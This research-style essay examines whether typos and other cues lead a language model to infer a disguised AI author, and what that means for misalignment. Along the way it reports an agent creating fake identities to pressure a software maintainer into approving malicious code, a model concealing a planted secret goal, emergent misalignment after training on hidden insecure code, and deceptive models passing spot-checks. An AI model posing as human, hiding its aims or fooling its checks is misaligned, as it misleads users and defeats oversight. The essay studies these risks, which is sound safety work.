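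Among their open questions, Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing language models an expert and an amateur demonstration of a task and measuring how often the models attribute each to a human or an AI. They also ask whether the answers depend on how good humans and AIs currently are at the task. This experiment varies the skill shown in the demonstration, and a researcher would only need to add typos to test their effect as well.

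Annotated chess games could be suitable texts. A chess engine can supply superhuman moves and check the moves of weaker players, while the written comments can contain typos without affecting the game. But people often cheat at online chess by using an engine, so a model might reasonably infer that the author is a human who cheated. Proofs that a computer can check would avoid this problem, though they are harder to produce in large numbers.

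The experiment should also compare human-like typos with an equal number of random ones. Both kinds make a text harder to read and more surprising, but only the human-like ones should suggest an author who is human or wants to seem human. If both have the same effect, the model is probably reacting to damaged text. The text should not include the author's name or a famous theorem, since the model might then identify the author from memorised text.

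A second measurement would test whether the inferred author affects honesty. After each text, the model would continue with claims that researchers can check, such as which side is winning or whether a further step in the proof is valid. A false claim could be an ordinary mistake, so the researchers would also need to ask the same question in a neutral prompt. Similarly, the Codex paper counts a model as misaligned only if the model could have given the output the user wanted and could tell that the user wanted it.

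A change in the attributed author should be easy to detect if the example is roughly right, because the probability of a disguised AI rises from 0.5% to 82.9%. Dishonesty would be much harder to detect. If one in a hundred disguised AIs is deceptive, about 0.8% of the continuations of otherwise flawless text with typos would come from a deceptive AI. If each of these contained a detectable lie and no other continuation contained a false claim, 360 continuations would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie. But if 5% of continuations contain a false claim anyway, researchers would have to distinguish 5% from about 5.8%, which by the usual statistical standards takes around 12,500 continuations of text with typos and as many of text without them.

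## Is a disguised AI author worse than an acknowledged one?

Suppose a predictor attributes a logically flawless proof with typos to an AI posing as a human. In the original example, the typos mostly moved probability from an acknowledged AI to a disguised one. That makes the output more dangerous if disguised AIs are more often misaligned, or if people are less careful with text that looks human-written.

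### What a disguise suggests about its author

To pass as a human, an AI must have some idea of what readers take for human and be willing to mislead them. It may also have an aim that readers would object to if they knew an AI wrote the text. Suppose the proof opens by apologizing for typos because the author is typing on a train. If an AI wrote this, the excuse is a lie that makes the author seem trustworthy. A good predictor should then expect more lies from the same author, perhaps about whether the last step of the proof is valid. Typos alone are weaker evidence that the author will lie, since "teh" gives a false impression without stating anything false.

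In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how one lie could affect the rest of a model's behaviour. They treat a chatbot as a character that a language model has learned to write, and they expect each training example to make the chatbot more like the sort of character who would respond that way. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to keep its instructions secret. When asked about them, the chatbot could answer "I don't know" or "I can't say". "I don't know" is untrue, so they predict that training on it would produce a character more willing to lie. They don't report an experiment on this case.

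An AI has already posed as a human for a harmful end. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent based on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities during an AISI test in July 2026 and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

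A disguise also removes a warning. When GPT-3.5 credited its article to "an AI writer", readers had a hint about the kind of author it was predicting. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about models that predict other AIs without users realising it. Users know that a machine produced the text, but they may believe it is imitating a human expert. If it is actually imitating an AI that imitates a human expert, the text may still look like the expert's.

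### An acknowledged AI can have secrets too

A disguise can be harmless, for example when a novelist asks for it. An AI that admits to being an AI may still hide its aims, which matter more than its authorship.

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its reasoning for it with a remark that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips and that it planned to keep the conversation away from the subject. It gave the user an ordinary, friendly answer, without ever pretending to be human.

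The researchers had planted the idea of a secret goal, so the example doesn't show how often models have one. They think it extremely implausible that training encouraged this particular goal. More likely, the model picked paperclips because stories about AI takeovers often use them. A predictor that identifies an author as an AI can draw on many such stories, including those about the Terminator and HAL 9000. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which training on more descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the assistant behave worse, while training on more descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

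Hubinger and colleagues call it "highly unsafe" to ask a predictor to predict itself or any other AI, since the predicted AI may not be safe. They therefore don't treat an AI's openness about its authorship as a safeguard. If every AI author is equally unacceptable, the typos hardly matter, because an AI almost certainly wrote the text with or without them.

But they make an exception for predicted AIs that are likely to be aligned. The problem is that the safety of the output then depends on how probable alignment is under the predictor's model of AIs. If most powerful AIs are misaligned under that model, the predictor will tend to predict misaligned authors, whether disguised or acknowledged. To compare the two kinds of author, we need to know how common misalignment is in each.

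### How much typos add to the risk

Suppose a predictor expects 3% of acknowledged AI authors and 30% of disguised ones to be misaligned, and treat human authors as harmless. These rates are illustrative, like the earlier numbers. Given only the text's correctness, the probability of a misaligned AI author is

0.990 × 3% + 0.010 × 30% ≈ 3.3%

With the typos, it is

0.164 × 3% + 0.829 × 30% ≈ 25%

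The typos make a misaligned author almost eight times as likely. But if 3% of both disguised and acknowledged AIs are misaligned, the probability of a misaligned author is about 3% with or without typos. If only 1% of disguised AIs are misaligned, because nearly all of them are well-behaved assistants following instructions, the typos lower that probability from 3.0% to 1.3%.

So whether typos increase the risk depends on which kind of AI is more often misaligned. If 3% of acknowledged AIs are misaligned, typos increase the risk when the rate for disguised AIs is above about 3.03%. The size of the increase depends on the gap between the two rates.

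A rate of 30% is a strong assumption. Suppose that every AI that chose its disguise for its own ends is misaligned, and that other disguised AIs are misaligned as often as acknowledged ones. The table shows how the risk changes with the share of disguised AIs that chose the disguise for their own ends.

| Disguised AIs that chose the disguise for their own ends | Disguised AIs that are misaligned | Risk from correctness alone | Risk from correctness and typos |
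|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 4% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 13% | 3.1% | 11% |
| 28% | 30% | 3.3% | 25% |
| 50% | 52% | 3.5% | 43% |

The same assumption can be stated in terms of how often AIs disguise themselves. For the rates to be 30% and 3%, about 9% of misaligned AI authors would have to be disguised, compared with 0.7% of the others, a ratio of about 13. A misaligned AI has good reason to pose as a human where people would refuse to deal with an AI. But if people already trust it as an AI assistant, it gains little from posing as a human and the disguise could expose it. I expect the ratio to depend heavily on the setting, but I have no measurements of it.

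These figures measure how often authors are misaligned, not how much harm they do. Suppose every misaligned author includes one harmful claim, and reviewers catch 80% of these claims in text they know an AI wrote but only 50% in text that looks human. If 3% of both disguised and acknowledged AIs are misaligned, the chance that a harmful claim gets past reviewers is 0.6% without typos and 1.3% with them. If the rates are 30% for disguised AIs and 3% for acknowledged ones, the chance is 0.7% without typos and 12.5% with them. A disguise can therefore do harm even if disguised AIs are no more often misaligned, because reviewers check human-looking text less carefully. Reviewers who check all model output equally carefully avoid this extra risk.

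### Insecure code, with and without a request

Experiments on code offer some evidence on whether concealment goes with worse behaviour in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for ordinary Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them.

The fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). This spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

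Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The researchers hypothesized that a well-meaning assistant could have written the requested code, whereas the unrequested flaws suggest malice.

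*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the unrequested version. The request's main effect was to prevent the spread to other behaviour.

The teaching version didn't completely prevent misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the training requests. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version now gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although the note said the answer would contain no intentional errors. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

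They also mixed the unrequested insecure code with harmless chat and tested the models with an instruction to answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% unrequested insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% unrequested insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
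| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | near zero | near zero |

The unrequested code caused more misbehaviour than the requested code, even when it was diluted with harmless chat. But the size of the difference is uncertain, because the researchers used a Python instruction to bring out the misbehaviour in one case and a teaching note in the other.

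Results like these suggest that typos could also be dangerous without any disguise. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for seafood and contained a poisonous ingredient. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The researchers didn't test typos, but if the harmful examples in a model's training data happened to contain many typos, typos might trigger harmful behaviour in the same way, even in a text that any human could have written.

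A trigger can also work without resembling the training data in its wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied models trained with prompts that asked for or explained the bad behaviour. This training suppressed the behaviour when those prompts were absent, but some new prompts brought it back. The most effective ones produced internal activity similar to the training prompt's, and this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than its text alone did.

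### Personas as an explanation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. They found that training on bad advice causes the effect, as training on bad code does. For example, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

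They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then strengthened them in the original model to see which ones made it misbehave. Ten features strongly affected misalignment, and weakening them in the fine-tuned models reduced it.

The most powerful feature is called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the experiment from the aligned ones.

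Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during its initial training, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, because strengthening those characters makes the answers more probable. Those characters also have other bad habits, which then appear in unrelated conversations. This is similar to inferring an author from a text, except that the evidence comes from fine-tuning rather than a prompt.

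The removal of safety training during fine-tuning would be a simpler explanation, but it can't be the whole one. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training to refuse harmful requests. That version started out with problems in a few narrow areas but no general misalignment, and fine-tuning on the bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

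They also rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for giving wrong answers. The original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning, while the retrained models sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a related change in four models whose parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to deception and manipulation and weakened features related to the model's identity as an assistant. Adjusting individual features made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

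These results link bad behaviour to a weaker assistant identity, which fits the idea that an AI posing as someone else is more dangerous. But the fine-tuning changed several things at once, so the weaker identity may be a side effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also report that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless human text. Imitating people may move a model away from its assistant character, but the answers were also slightly incoherent, and the researchers call this work preliminary.

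These characters also don't resemble a careful impostor. Six of the ten features relate to sarcasm, and strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character. An AI trying to pass as a trustworthy mathematician would avoid suggestions such as robbing a bank.

### Why typos are different from insecure code

In the code experiment, the unrequested flaws were both harmful to the user and concealed, while the requested flaws were neither. Typos are visible and mostly harmless, and they might conceal only who wrote the text. The experiment therefore can't show that concealing a harmless fact would cause the same spread of bad behaviour.

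A comparison of two kinds of bad advice comes closer to isolating the effect of concealment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on either obviously wrong advice or subtly wrong advice, whose errors readers were less likely to notice. Making the errors harder to notice led to only slightly more misalignment. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers. But the assistant didn't disclose its errors in either version, so disclosing them might make a larger difference.

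The assistant in the code experiment was also openly an AI when it left security flaws in its users' code. If anything, the result shows that an acknowledged AI can be dangerous when it conceals something other than its authorship.

Fine-tuning on thousands of examples also differs from showing a predictor one long text, though the difference may matter less than it seems. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that prompts and fine-tuning change a model's character through some of the same internal representations. A single text could therefore shift a model in a similar direction, though probably less strongly and for less time.

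The comparison is most useful for understanding requested typos. Marks and colleagues note that praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising one for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. If a prompt includes an open request for a proof in the style of a tired student, the request explains the typos and the predictor has little reason to infer a bad aim. In the calculation above, this would keep the misalignment rate for disguised AIs close to 3%. If the typos instead come from filtering, the predictor has no request to explain them.

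### Training a model to claim it is human

We have assumed so far that the model is a predictor. A predictor that imitates a helpful human will say it is human if asked, because a human would say so. The answer is an accurate prediction, even though it is a false statement about the system.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues warn that this changes if the model is really an agent, a system that pursues its own goals. Training it to claim to be human would then teach it to lie to its users, and could make it much less aligned. Training it to add typos is milder, because a typo isn't a claim. But a developer who rewards a model whenever readers mistake it for a person may reward false claims about its identity as well as typos.

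The persona account makes a similar prediction without assuming that the model is an agent, since training on lies should favour a character who is willing to lie. Dubiński and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that told it to get trivia wrong but to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. When they later used the same prompt with non-trivia questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's.

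The version trained on its own answers didn't misbehave when the prompt asked for right answers or when it asked for obvious ones. The lies were also about trivia, not about being human. Still, the model had learned to lie in one narrow area, and an instruction to be truthful everywhere else didn't fully stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

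## What should one ask a predictor for instead?

Suppose a mathematician needs an error-free proof of 1,500 steps. A person who makes mistakes in 1% of steps has about one chance in 3.5 million of writing one, while the AIs in the original example have one chance in ten. Given only that the proof is correct, a predictor would put the probability that an acknowledged AI wrote it at 99%. If the proof also contained typos, most of that probability would shift to an AI posing as a human.

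Leaving the typos out is easy and may even improve the proof. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor spends some of its capacity on details such as synonyms, formatting and grammar. They suggest making the format and tone clear in the request to leave more capacity for the content. Misspellings are hard to predict, so asking for them uses up some of that capacity.

But even then, the most likely author is an AI. The mathematician can either make a human author plausible again, or accept an AI author and try to get a trustworthy one.

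### Ask for less

The most direct way to make a human author plausible is to ask for something people could have produced. Hubinger and colleagues have in mind whatever a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. A request can also describe one researcher on a good day, well rested and in a good mood. A long series of someone's best research days could be very useful.

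To find out how much to ask for, they suggest ordering requests from most to least likely, measuring the quality of the output at each step, and stopping when it no longer improves. For example, a user might ask for a proof by a graduate student, then by a leading expert, then by a team with five years to spend, then by someone who has never made a mistake. If the last request gives no better proofs than the third, the third already got the best proofs the model can produce, and the stronger wording only makes an AI author more likely.

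Decision transformers, models that predict a score for their output before writing it, allow finer control because a user can ask for a score of 7 instead of just a high one. But the user can just as easily ask for a score that no text in the training data reached, so Hubinger and colleagues consider these models more dangerous when used carelessly.

If a model can do more than any group of people, this method won't bring out the extra ability. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that the first models able to transform society could still do enough within human limits to help make their successors safe. They also worried that less careful users might ask for more than humans can do, since changing a request is much cheaper than training a new model.

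The mathematician needs the full proof but can ask for it in parts, such as 15 lemmas (intermediate results) of 100 steps each. A person gets each lemma right 37% of the time. If an AI gets it right 90% of the time, a correct lemma has a 79% probability of coming from a human. If the mathematician checks each lemma and asks again after a failure, getting all 15 takes about 41 human attempts, compared with 3.5 million for the whole proof at once.

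Each lemma needs its own prompt. Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding one result into the next request, because a year of research that appears overnight is less likely than research that took a year. A prompt with 14 flawless lemmas contains 1,400 faultless steps, which also suggests that an AI wrote them. The mathematician therefore has to combine the lemmas without the predictor. Finding the right lemmas may be the hardest part of the proof, though the mathematician can ask the predictor for promising ways to divide the problem.

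### Ask for the work behind the result

Asking for a record like a mathematician's notebook, with dead ends, crossed-out lines and corrections, can make a human author more likely because it explains how a person got the proof right. The careful rereader from the earlier example, who makes errors in 0.1% of steps, has a 22% chance of writing 1,500 faultless steps. With the AI's chance still at one in ten, the probability of a human author rises from almost nothing to 95%.

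The record has to include enough checking to make this believable, such as a colleague's objections and a revision two months later. An error rate of 0.1% may be optimistic, since published papers still contain mistakes after expert review.

Dead ends alone are weak evidence that a person wrote a proof. An AI can invent them, and models trained to reason step by step write false starts anyway. If they are merely added to a proof that no person could have got right, they have the same problem as typos. The mathematician therefore has to ask for something less than a flawless proof, such as the best version after two rounds of review, with doubtful steps marked. About one in five such proofs would be flawless, and the mathematician would have to check which ones.

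The mistakes should be ones that the author notices and fixes. If the prompt contains uncorrected substantive mistakes, the predictor may make more of them, as Codex did when its prompt contained buggy code.

Step-by-step reasoning also gives the model more computation by splitting a hard prediction into easier ones. Hubinger and colleagues expect that competitive systems will need it. But good reasoning, like strong chess, increasingly suggests that an AI wrote the text, so they want the request to make clear that the reasoner is human.

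### Give the text a real source and date

A user can lower the prior probability of an AI author by dating the text to a year like 2015, when capable AIs wrote hardly any pages. But anyone can type "2015", and a model may not treat a typed date as good evidence of when the text was written. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected excerpts dated after 2022, but it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100. It also accepted an article about snow in New York in July. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

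One proposal is for developers to label every training document with its true web address and date, placed between special markers at random points in the text. A model that has seen only true labels in training can learn to rely on them, so users could later supply a false one, such as a 2015 date for a new proof. This works only if the model has learned how developers collected its training data and doesn't treat users' prompts as part of that data.

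A 2015 date makes an AI author unlikely only to the extent that such dates are reliable. Suppose one in 10,000 pages labelled 2015 is really a recent page with the usual mix of authors. For the 1,500-step proof, the label raises the probability of a human author from 0.003% to 22%. Adding typos then raises it to 96%, because the label has already made disguised AIs rare. Typos would work as intended in this case, but developers would first need reliable dates. Pew Research Center found dates on only 10% to 15% of web pages.

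A model trained on recent text may also have learned that nobody published this proof in 2015. It might treat the request as fiction, or infer that a superintelligence had manipulated the past. Training only on old text avoids the contradiction but excludes a lot of data. Even then, the model might use its own existence as evidence about what happened later.

Developers could instead keep recent text but remove everything written by AIs. The model would still read about AIs, but it might learn that the text it has to predict never comes from one. Any AI text that gets through the filter contradicts that rule and is likely to be the best disguised. If a filter catches 99% of acknowledged AI text but only 50% of disguised AI text, the probability that a disguised AI wrote the proof rises from 1% to about 34%, even if the proof contains no typos.

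It is also hard to control what a model learns from the way its data was collected. Hubinger and colleagues recommend making the collection procedure as simple as possible, because a simple procedure is easier for a model to learn correctly. A cutoff date is simpler than a filter that classifies each page by its likely author.

They think even a perfect filter has a possibly fatal weakness, because a malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants. The text would then be correctly labeled as human-written, even though an AI had decided what it should say. Old text offers better protection, since the predictor has less reason to believe that such an AI existed at the time.

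### Name an AI author

An openly acknowledged AI can be both superhumanly correct and good at spelling, so its text contains no conflict. The remaining concern is whether the AI is trustworthy. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a world where AI companies have adopted a safer way of building AIs, such as whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). The description could also include better coordination between companies and more thorough testing than in the real world.

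The user still has to know which method to name. If the predictor is confident that the method doesn't work, it will treat news reports of the method's success as signs of a mistake or manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer this approach as a backstop, in case a request for a human author fails and the predictor writes as an AI anyway.

Developers have mostly trained chatbots to present themselves as AIs, although Hubinger and colleagues wrote that training a model to act as an AI was "likely not a good idea". But an assistant made by predicting a helpful human will claim to be human, so Hubinger and colleagues proposed predicting a human who pretends to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the human's answer as an AI's.

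According to Marks and colleagues, developers select such an AI character from those a model learned in its initial training, but the model still sometimes talks like a human character. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining sugar cravings, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

Attributing the text to a good AI in the prompt can have some effect. A passage on the forum page for the post by Marks and colleagues describes a model producing suitable text when the prompt attributes a conversation to a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. But a deceptive AI would introduce itself in the same words, so the label does little to distinguish a good AI from a deceptive one. Rewarding helpful answers has the same weakness, because an AI pretending to be helpful would earn the reward too.

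Changing what the model expects AIs to be like may work better. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on safety. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed in how much text about AI they had seen. For two of the models, they added invented documents, such as articles and stories, about AIs behaving well or badly. These made up about 1% of the training text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions, one of which was misaligned. For example, an AI designing its successor could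 follow its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before fine-tuning.

| Training text | Questions with matching added documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

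Adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI, and also helped on questions that the added documents didn't cover. The model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, when both had the same fine-tuning and were prompted to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The added text lowered average scores on ability tests by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the text only in the last tenth of the initial training.

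After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more bad behaviour early may make it easier to remove later. These were small models choosing between two listed actions. That is very different from writing a proof, where a misaligned author could hide a false step among 1,500 good ones.

Other work also suggests that a model's characters come from its initial training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of internal activity linked to character traits form early and can still be used to steer the finished assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes writing the desired character into the training data. A language model that follows a written statement of values adds short first-person reflections to ordinary documents, and fine-tuning later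 ties the assistant to the character in those reflections. The model would then have learned about a trustworthy AI author before anyone asked for one.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much an assistant's character explains its behaviour, and some goals might not belong to the character. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of their work, longer and more intensive fine-tuning might make assistants less like characters. Naming a good character would then give less assurance that the assistant will behave well.

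### Check the author first

Before using any of these requests, the mathematician can test which author the model infers, for example by adding "This text was written by" to the end of a draft and comparing the probabilities of "a human" and "an AI", with and without the typos. With the special markers for source and date, a user could get the model's best guess at the source at any point in the text.

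However, a disguised AI would sign as a human. The probability of the byline "a human" for the 1,500-step proof is then 1% when the model uses only correctness, and 84% when it also uses the typos. The real probability of a human author is 0.2%, so the 84% only makes it look as if the typos solved the problem. The added line should therefore come from someone other than the author.

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether developers could label known AI text in the training data, so that a predicted label would show when a model is predicting another model. This wouldn't rely on the author's word. But developers can only label the AI text they recognise, and they won't recognise text that is disguised well.

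Fine-tuning can distort the measurement too. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a simple probability problem (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model was supposed to continue the user's message, but it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the model before fine-tuning usually gave each result about 50%. A fine-tuned model's probability for a word, including its probability for "an AI", may therefore reflect what its assistant character prefers.

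The format of the question also matters. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file. The mathematician should therefore run the test in the same format as the real request, preferably on a base model.

Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the lowest AI reading makes errors more likely. If 1,000 prompts all lead the predictor to infer an AI author and the test wrongly passes 1% of them, about ten will look safe. A low AI reading is therefore only weak evidence that a prompt is safe, though a high one is still a good reason to change it.

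If the model is deceptive, it might recognise the test and give the reassuring answer. Hubinger and colleagues distrust spot-checks for this reason, and because a deceptive model could gamble that it won't be checked when it matters. A single unchecked output might be enough to cause a catastrophe. There is also no way to look up what a human would have written in a world that never existed.

### Which options work for the long proof?

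The next table applies the requests to the 1,500-step proof. As before, it assumes that 3% of acknowledged AIs and 30% of disguised ones are misaligned, and that human authors are harmless. For the named AI, it assumes that better training text reduces the 3% fivefold, to 0.6%, as in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the effect for proofs. Spelling affects only the rows that mention typos.

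| Request | Human | Acknowledged AI | Disguised AI | Misaligned author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 0.003% | 99% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Whole proof with typos | 0.2% | 16% | 83% | 25% |
| One of 15 separate lemmas | 79% | 21% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Proof with a record of thorough checking | 95% | 4.7% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| True-looking 2015 label | 22% | 77% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 2015 label and typos | 96% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
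| Model trained on filtered text | 0.2% | 66% | 34% | 12% |
| Named AI, with better training text | about 0% | about 100% | about 0% | 0.6% |

The record of thorough checking does best if the predictor believes that people can check that well. If it doesn't, the result is close to the first row. Separate lemmas look almost as safe, but the mathematician needs 15 of them. If their authors are independent, the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 10%, which is higher than for the whole proof without typos. But a bad lemma is easier to find than a bad step in a long proof.

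Filtering makes things worse in this example because it leaves so many disguised AIs behind. The date label is useful only if developers have trained the model with such labels. A mathematician with an ordinary chatbot can ask for a proof by an acknowledged AI, but can't change the text the chatbot learned from, so the risk stays at about 3%.

In every case someone has to check the proof. One reason Hubinger and colleagues distrust formal checking is that people rarely want output that a computer can verify. A mathematical proof is an exception. The mathematician can ask for the proof in Lean, run the checker before reading anything, and discard any explanation or advice that comes with it. A misaligned author could still exploit a flaw in the checker, but would have much less opportunity to persuade anyone.
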